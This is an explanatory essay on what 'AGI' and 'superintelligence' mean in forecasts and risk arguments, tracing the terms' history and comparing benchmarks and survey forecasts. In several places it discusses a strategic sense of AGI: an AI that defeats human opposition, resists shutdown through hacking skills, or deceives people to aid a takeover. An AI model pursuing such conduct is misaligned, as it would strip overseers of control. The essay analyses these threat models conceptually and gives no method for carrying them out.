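# What "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to in AI timelines and in AI risk arguments

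## The argument, the words and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are names for kinds of AI that would match or exceed human beings across a wide range of mental work. Forecasters attach dates to these words. Other people, and sometimes the same people, argue that AI of this kind could wipe out humanity or take control of its future. It is natural to put the dates and the dangers together, roughly like this (the year is a placeholder):

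1. AGI will probably exist by 2035.
2. AGI could destroy humanity.
3. So by 2035 AI could probably destroy humanity.

The argument is valid only if "AGI" means the same thing both times. Suppose the forecaster means software that can do most office jobs as well as a paid professional, while the person worried about extinction means a system that could defeat every effort by governments, armies and engineers to switch it off. The conclusion then doesn't follow without a further argument that the office software could also defeat those efforts, which it may or may not be able to do.

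The argument lacks a premise linking software that can automate work to a system able to overpower humanity. If *p* is the probability of work-automating software by 2035, and *q* is the probability that, given such software, an overpowering system follows within *d* years, then the probability of an overpowering system by 2035 + *d* is at least *p* × *q*. It could be higher because such a system might also come by another route. With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.4 and *d* = 10, figures chosen only for illustration, the probability is at least 20% by 2045, which is a much weaker claim than 50% by 2035. This is also only the probability that such a system would exist, not that it would attack anyone.

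People who dismiss the danger can make the same mistake in the other direction, by arguing that AGI is already here and we are all fine, so the worry about AGI was silly.

Three senses of "AGI" cover most of the uses relevant here. In the research sense, AGI is a system with a broad, flexible ability to learn and solve problems, rather than a system for one task. By this definition, a system that is mediocre at many kinds of problems might qualify, but an excellent chess program does not.

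In the economic sense, AGI is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term from jasmi.news, notes that OpenAI's mission statement uses the word this way, for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the strategic sense, AGI is a system, or a population of systems, that can achieve its goals despite human opposition. Such a system need not be very general. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes an "uncontrollable AI" that might be practically impossible to shut down simply because of its hacking skills.

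### Equivocation, vagueness and disagreement about facts

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses in an argument that needs a single sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so happiness must be death. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second. Each premise sounds acceptable by itself, and the repeated word makes the change in meaning easy to miss.

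A speaker equivocates in the AGI argument when the reasons for the date apply to one kind of system, the reasons for the danger apply to another, and no single reading of "AGI" has reasons behind both lines. A speaker who means superintelligence in both lines, and who has reasons to expect it by 2035, is not equivocating, even if a listener who knows only the economic sense of "AGI" hears a fallacy. That speaker may still be badly wrong about 2035.

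Vagueness is a milder problem, in which a term has one sense but unclear boundaries. People who agree on what "tall" means can still disagree about whether a man of 1.80 metres is tall. The economic sense of AGI is vague in this way, since "most" work might mean 51% of it or 90%. Setting a precise threshold could move a forecast by some years, but it would not show that software able to do office work could also seize power.

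Forecasters can also disagree about facts, which no definition will settle. Two forecasters can agree on exactly what a system must do, while one expects such a system in 2030 and the other in 2050.

One way to check an argument for equivocation is to replace "AGI" with the full description wherever it occurs. If the argument relied on a shift in meaning, its conclusion will clearly no longer follow, whereas a disagreement about facts will remain.

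### Where the words came from

The oldest of the relevant terms, "ultraintelligent machine", did not include a human-level stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

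Good had been less cheerful in a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes. He wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The passage already treated the end of paid work and the possible end of humanity as consequences of the same explosion.

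The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He used it for systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples include managing a mine or a factory and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or to have any ability the work didn't need.

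Something close to all three senses appears in Gubrud's paper. Its definition includes general reasoning and the replacement of human labour, and its subject is who could overpower whom. But Gubrud worried most about an arms race between states with autonomous factories and weapons. He also discussed machines escaping human control, but found a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself" even more frightening. He mostly treats AGI as something governments use against each other, whereas the strategic sense concerns an AI that prevails in pursuit of its own goals.

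The term was coined a second time around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

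Goertzel passed over "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed rude when the chess computer Deep Blue was so good at chess. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" gave him the contrast he wanted with narrow systems, and it also recalled the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Neither these reasons nor his own loose definition, which jasmi.news quotes, mentions jobs or power. The definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created.

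In the same years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998). He ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person does; nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His division of superintelligence into three forms is also later than the 1998 definition.

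### Why human-level AI and superintelligence looked like one event

These definitions are far apart, but early writers could switch between them without much harm because they expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost at once. Bostrom headed one section of the 1998 paper "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence". His reasons included that AIs would help to build better AIs, that funding would increase sharply as the payoff from each improvement rose, and that a skill one AI had learned could be copied to the next without repeating the training.

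Bostrom also had an argument that did not depend on the AIs' own cleverness. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, a human-level AI on new hardware thinks twice as fast after 18 months and sixteen times as fast after six years. The argument is weakest in assuming that this trend continues. In the same paper, he doubted that Moore's law, the regularity behind the 18-month figure, had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or roughly 2012. If human-level AI arrived later than that, this argument for superintelligence would need new support.

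A more dramatic version hands the chip design to the AIs themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers, who traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, sets it out in his study of these arguments (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). Suppose that each doubling of processor speed takes two years of design work, measured in the designers' own time. The first doubling takes the AIs two calendar years. They now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and so on:

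2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Taken literally, the argument implies that speed becomes infinite four years after human-level AI. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this, but the argument still matters if the series stops early, because the designers are already eight times as fast after three and a half years. The argument also assumes that only design takes time, whereas a chip factory that takes three years to build would still take that long however fast the engineers think.

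Some people who expected machines to pass the human level did not have a calculation like this in mind. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), reports that the AGI pioneers fully expected AGI to become superintelligence, and quotes Goertzel: "The human level is an arbitrary point." That seems right, and it is a good reason to think that progress would continue past the human level, but not to think that it would be fast.

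In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom judged that reaching human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might be swift. In another short piece, he described an intelligence explosion that took weeks or hours, but also allowed for a gradual transition with many participants.

The forecasts reflect this expectation too. Chalmers lists four predictions to illustrate how soon advocates thought all this would happen. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky expected a "singularity" (a runaway intelligence explosion) by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Yudkowsky later disowned his estimate. The four predictions are about different events. That hardly matters if superintelligence follows human-level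 AI within a year or two, but if the gap is thirty years, the dates can't be compared directly.

Chalmers's own argument keeps them separate. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three steps: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest in going on, or active prevention. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

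Chalmers deliberately made those time limits loose. But a critic who expects human-level AI soon and slow gains after that can still see which premise to reject. It is also clear that his 2010 forecast, which put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, applies to AI and not to AI++. Even AI++ is defined by its level of intelligence, so reaching the strategic sense takes one more premise, that a mind so far ahead of ours would defeat us in a conflict.

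### Transformative AI

By 2016 some people wanted a term that did not measure machines against the human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was about to make AI risk a priority. He meant the term to be more inclusive than "AGI" or "superintelligence". For example, a system that read the scientific literature, produced hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while lacking many abilities that people have.

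Superintelligence would very probably be transformative, but transformative AI need not be superintelligent, so the probability of transformative AI by any given year should be at least as high as that of superintelligence. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10%, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, not all of which require copying most of what a brain does. Anyone who quotes his figure as a forecast of superintelligence ignores that reasoning. He also warned that the risks and benefits of transformative AI could differ from those of superintelligence.

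The new term is also loose. Under Karnofsky's more detailed definition, AI has to fit only one of three descriptions: systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology; systems that could do, at similar cost, the tasks that account for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages; or surveillance, weapons or other AI technology that itself drives a transition on that scale. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether it refers to an economic milestone or a military one.

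Some people have kept raising the level of ability they mean by "AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something involving consciousness or a soul. Musser's article appeared after OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its new model Astra. It treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

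Some texts treat the two terms as synonyms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the Marine Corps University's website, introduces its subject as "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and defines it, in words very close to Bostrom's, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in all relevant domains. A reader who applied that definition to an economic forecast of AGI by 2035 would expect superintelligence by 2035, without finding any argument for the step from AGI to superintelligence.

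## Research and economic definitions of AGI, and where they part

The abilities that research and economic definitions of AGI describe are fairly closely linked in people, since someone who learns quickly and knows a lot can usually hold down an office job. They are much less closely linked in current AI systems, so a forecast can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

### Universal intelligence

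Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

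In their framework, an agent receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds with new observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can a maze or an exam. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into probabilities for its next action.
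- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
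- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents do well on average if they follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and predicts 58.

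Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits (weight 1/8) and a complex one of 10 bits (weight 1/1,024). A specialist that earns full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in both scores about 0.063. The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence for the same reason. It can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

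Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A worse problem is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter thought that the difference between reasonable languages would be small, but Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of language can make any agent optimal. For example, if the language had a three-bit command for chess, Deep Blue would get a high score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, but accepts relating intelligence to decisions in many environments.

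The formula provides a scale for intelligence but no threshold at which a machine becomes an AGI, and it doesn't refer to humans. The score also doesn't show whether a system could defeat humanity. A very high score would require success in some environments that contain opponents, but the sum combines these with countless others.

### Learning speed

Legg and Hutter also considered whether a young child, who learns faster, is as intelligent as an adult, who knows how to avoid many mistakes. They thought disagreement over this question was about time. Someone who solves a hard problem at once may just have seen it before, and someone who solves it eventually may just have tried everything, so intelligence seems to be a matter of adapting quickly.

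François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

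For example, if two programs play an unfamiliar card game with equal skill, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. He worried that developers could get high scores by using enough training data. Bennett interprets Chollet's AGI as a system that can acquire new skills at least as well as a human.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that this approach may be too narrow in practice, because a test made of abstract puzzles could end up measuring only aptitude for abstract puzzles. It also notes that Chollet's definition doesn't settle whether a system that only responds to prompts could qualify. Learning efficiency is also an imperfect guide to economic value, because a slow learner can be an excellent accountant once it has learned accountancy, and its employer may not care that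 it took fifty million examples.

### Levels and domains

The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, grades AI systems separately on generality and on performance relative to people. Its performance levels run from 0 (No AI) through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to 5 (Superhuman). Competent means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th and Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The framework sets out these levels in a grid with one column for narrow systems, such as Deep Blue at the Virtuoso level, and another for general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2* (2024) reproduces part of this grid.

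The framework has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI that people use as a tool to AI that acts as an independent agent. This separation is sensible because a system can be very capable and still act only when someone asks it to.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) observes that the grid does not settle which tasks count. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that this question has no general answer, because a system is general only relative to a set of tasks and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. "Can do any task" is impossible if taken literally, since some tasks amount to problems that no program can solve. Narrowing the tasks to a feasible list makes the definition depend entirely on what the list includes. "Human-level" is not much clearer until someone specifies which humans. These arguments show that a definition of AGI needs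 a list of tasks, but they are no reason to think that nobody can write a useful one.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on human mental tests. The list covers ten domains worth ten points each, and an AGI scores the full 100.

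| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends on weighting the ten scores equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit is one choice among many. They also warn that a system could score 90 and still be unable to store new long-term memories, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. The score of 57 is for a model released in 2025. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures for a frontier model from this table, but those figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

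Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Their test compares an AI with one well-educated person, whereas an economy relies on many kinds of specialists, such as surgeons, welders and tax lawyers. The test leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they do not offer the score as a prediction of automation.

### OpenAI's definition, word by word

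OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition still requires deciding what nearly every word in it means, even though it sounds much more concrete than universal intelligence.

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system works for a week without help, or that it also decides what is worth working on. An assistant that completes every assignment but never proposes one is autonomous only in the first sense. The difference hardly matters to an employer with plenty of assignments to give, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI pursuing its own goals.

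Whether a system "outperforms" humans depends on which humans it is compared with and how performance is measured. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that the comparison could be with the best human at each task, a random human or an average one. The measure matters because a system might produce better work at a higher price, or slightly worse work almost for free, and an employer might well prefer the second.

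"Most" could refer to tasks, working hours, jobs or wages. Suppose each job consists of ten tasks and a system has a 90% chance of being able to do each task, independently of the others. On average, the system can do 90% of tasks, but it can do all ten in only about 35% of jobs. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". Fletcher and Vu Khan report that his test is whether employers would hire an AI agent for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs without knowing that it was an AI.

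In its ordinary sense, "economically valuable work" includes physical work. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which make up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. About 80% of working time is exposed to either robots or language models. If exposure were enough, machines would already meet the "most" threshold. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Whether "outperform" includes price could therefore move the date of AGI by decades.

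The phrase also doesn't specify which period's work counts. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and tractors and combine harvesters now outperform humans at most of the work that was valuable then. People don't consider tractors AGI, partly because tractors need drivers and partly because people found other work to do. If the list of valuable work keeps changing as machines take over parts of it, machines could become extraordinarily capable and still not outperform humans at most of it for a long time.

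### Measuring paid work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 were designed to measure part of the economic sense of AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, covers the highest-earning occupations that consist mainly of digital tasks, 44 in total, within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their real work, such as making a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

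For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so which work is "better" is partly a matter of taste. The 47.6% figure also counts ties as successes, which is a lower bar than "outperform".

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on whole freelance projects. They bought finished work from professionals, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork, and assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average. Each agent got the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the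 original. The best agent's automation rate, the proportion of projects on which it met that standard, was 2.5%.

Within a single month, someone could have cited GDPval's 47.6% as evidence that AI was close to doing most office work, or the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% as evidence that it was far from it. Both figures are reasonable because the benchmarks test different work. GDPval uses shorter tasks with complete instructions, while the Remote Labor Index includes many long projects in design, audio and video, which were harder for AI agents than writing and research.

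The second figure rose sixfold over the next nine months, though it is still far from "most". The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The top score covers 218 of the 240 projects, and would be 14.6% if the other 22 were counted as failures.

The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever it cost. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, while the whole set cost about $144,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about 17% of the money. Mazeika and colleagues also report dollars earned, which may be the better measure for the economic definition of AGI.

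Perfect scores on both benchmarks would not show that AI could do most economically valuable work. GDPval leaves out manual labour, work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge, and communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models performed worse when given less context, as office workers often are. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index leaves out physical labour, projects whose results take time to judge, and direct dealings with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

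### Jagged ability

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a profile that people in AI call "jagged". A person with those scores would probably have a neurological disorder. Human mental abilities are correlated to some extent, which is the pattern behind the *g* factor. So it didn't seem to matter much whether human-level intelligence was defined by learning, knowledge or work, because a machine that met one definition would presumably soon meet the others.

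Jagged ability undermines that presumption. A model can know more than any professor and still be a poor employee because it forgets what its manager explained the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe workarounds that hide this weakness, such as giving the model a huge amount of text to reread each time. They think this becomes inefficient and eventually fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a test of short tasks will make a model look closer to replacing an employee than it is.

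*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of smoother progress. It draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 work tasks. AI improved broadly and continuously across the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of them, so progress may be less jagged than a list of striking successes and failures suggests. But the sample includes only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly address, which leaves out many of the areas where AI is weakest. Abilities can also all improve steadily while remaining at very different levels.

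Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Four cases

The table applies the three senses of AGI to one real kind of system and three hypothetical ones.

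| System | Research sense | Economic sense | Strategic sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current frontier model | Partly: broad but uneven | No, judging by the Remote Labor Index | Not measured by these tests |
| A remote worker that can do any office job but takes no initiative | Probably | Depends on "highly autonomous" and "most" | Not on its own |
| A narrow system that is decisive in cyber conflict | No | No | Possibly |
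| A fast general learner with little knowledge | Yes for Chollet, not yet for Hendrycks and colleagues | Not yet | Not yet |

The frontier model is the hardest to classify under research definitions of AGI, because it handles a very wide range of problems but may still fail basic tests of memory. Two people could both be right about what it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one cares mainly about breadth and the other requires every ability of an educated adult.

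The remote worker would transform the labour market, and many people would readily call it AGI. It might still fail the strictest reading of OpenAI's definition, because it never decides what to do and can't do physical work such as roofing. It would not pursue goals against human opposition unless somebody told it to. Its scores on office work would not show whether many copies of it could win a conflict on behalf of the people giving the orders.

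The cyber system could be the most dangerous of the four, yet it would fail every research and economic test in this section. Winning on computer networks might not be enough to defeat people, because they can cut cables and bomb data centres. But if it is enough, a forecast of AGI in the research or economic sense could give the wrong date for the danger, possibly one that is too late.

A system that counts as AGI under a research definition because of its ability to learn might be unable to write an invoice when it is first switched on. If it can learn a profession in an afternoon, it would meet the research and economic definitions at practically the same time. If each profession takes a year and a large data centre, the two dates could be decades apart. A forecaster who predicts such a system for 2035 therefore also has to say how fast it will learn before anyone can work out the effect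 on jobs such as accounting.

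## What AGI forecasts actually predict

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to decide what would count as its arrival. Different forecasters have chosen passing a set of exams, being able to do every human task, or a majority vote of experts. People who quote the resulting dates often don't mention which criterion the forecaster used.

### Exams, a video game and a model car

Metaculus, a website where people submit predictions and earn points for accuracy, has two AGI questions that others often cite. One of them is about the first "weakly general AI system". An early version of it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had no "weakly" in the title. To qualify under that text, a system must be able to:

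- chat well enough to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret (if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?);
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
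- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

A single integrated system must meet all four conditions, so four specialised programs in one package would not count. Metaculus notes that a typical college-educated person could easily meet them all.

Nothing in the list tests whether a system can hold down a job, as typical college-educated people can. A program could pass every test and still do a week's bookkeeping badly. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that they have one, so the forecast is partly about when someone will test a frontier model on a video game from 1984.

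The other Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", is harder to satisfy. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* lists the criteria as of February 2026. The system must hold a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, without hostile judges identifying it as an AI. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, and average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes the fourth condition, solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. It also has an older, stricter version of the exam condition, so the criteria have become slightly easier to meet over the years.

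Fooling hostile judges for two hours would be some evidence that a system can deceive people, which would help it in a takeover. But a system that could break into every computer network on Earth would not count as general AI until it had also used a robot to assemble a model car.

The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October 2025. The criteria hardly changed in that time, so the movement must mostly come from forecasters changing their minds about AI. In February 2026, the forecast was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki. Later that year, the median was back to November 2030, and the median for weakly general AI was September 2027.

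Metaculus also has a separate question about superintelligence. The median forecast is that it will follow weakly general AI by 28 months, with half of the probability between about 8 and 117 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that superintelligence will arrive before any system can pass the exams and assemble the model car that the general AI question requires. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, it would be a mistake to read the three dates as successive stages of a single forecast.

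Another question is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the forecast is 1%. This is weak evidence that AGI would be safe, because forecasters can't receive points for correctly predicting extinction. But it shows that many people who expect AGI within a few years do not equate its arrival with human extinction.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that forecasting platforms have to narrow "AGI" to something people can check. They think this alone probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in expert surveys, because narrower targets are easier to reach.

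### Every task and every job

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. It also told them to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

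Grace and colleagues also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The jury exception and the instruction to think about feasibility applied to these questions too. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, there seems to be nothing left for the surgeon to do. HLMI therefore seems almost to guarantee that full automation is feasible, yet the forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues compare the 50% dates from all three survey rounds and show that the gap is not limited to one round.

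| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Individual researchers may not have believed both dates. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation. But the samples came from the same population, so the difference between the dates probably comes at least partly from the questions.

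Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". They may also have considered adoption, despite the instruction not to. Finally, they reached the question about full automation only after estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and after naming an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

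The last explanation seems the most promising to me as a reader of the numbers would put it: concrete examples make people notice obstacles.

Two other results from the survey support it. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems within 27 years, three years later than the date for every task, even though solving these problems is one of those tasks and doesn't depend on bodies or adoption. When respondents named the last jobs to be automated, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, roughly their own line of work, rather than in manual trades. Different people answered these questions, so this evidence is only suggestive, but "every task" may have made respondents think of typical tasks rather than the hardest ones.

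The way a question is framed can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. This gave 17 years for the people asked for years and 34 for those asked for probabilities. The 2047 date combines the two groups. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift dates by 10 to 15 years under a single definition, so a five-year difference between two surveys may mean very little.

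Another survey in the series followed the 2023 one in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace said its results should be out soon, in reply to a question in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as the latest figure.

The initials HLMI have also stood for easier targets. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's report on a survey from 2012 and 2013, defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reported a 2019 survey, used "human-level machine intelligence" for machines that collectively outperform the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. A graph of HLMI forecasts from all these surveys would partly reflect changes in the definition.

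Even specialists confuse the survey definitions. Sarma and colleagues attribute the "most human professions" wording to the 2023 survey, which asked about every task. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although respondents were told to ignore adoption when answering that question. If specialists can misread the definitions, some respondents probably did too.

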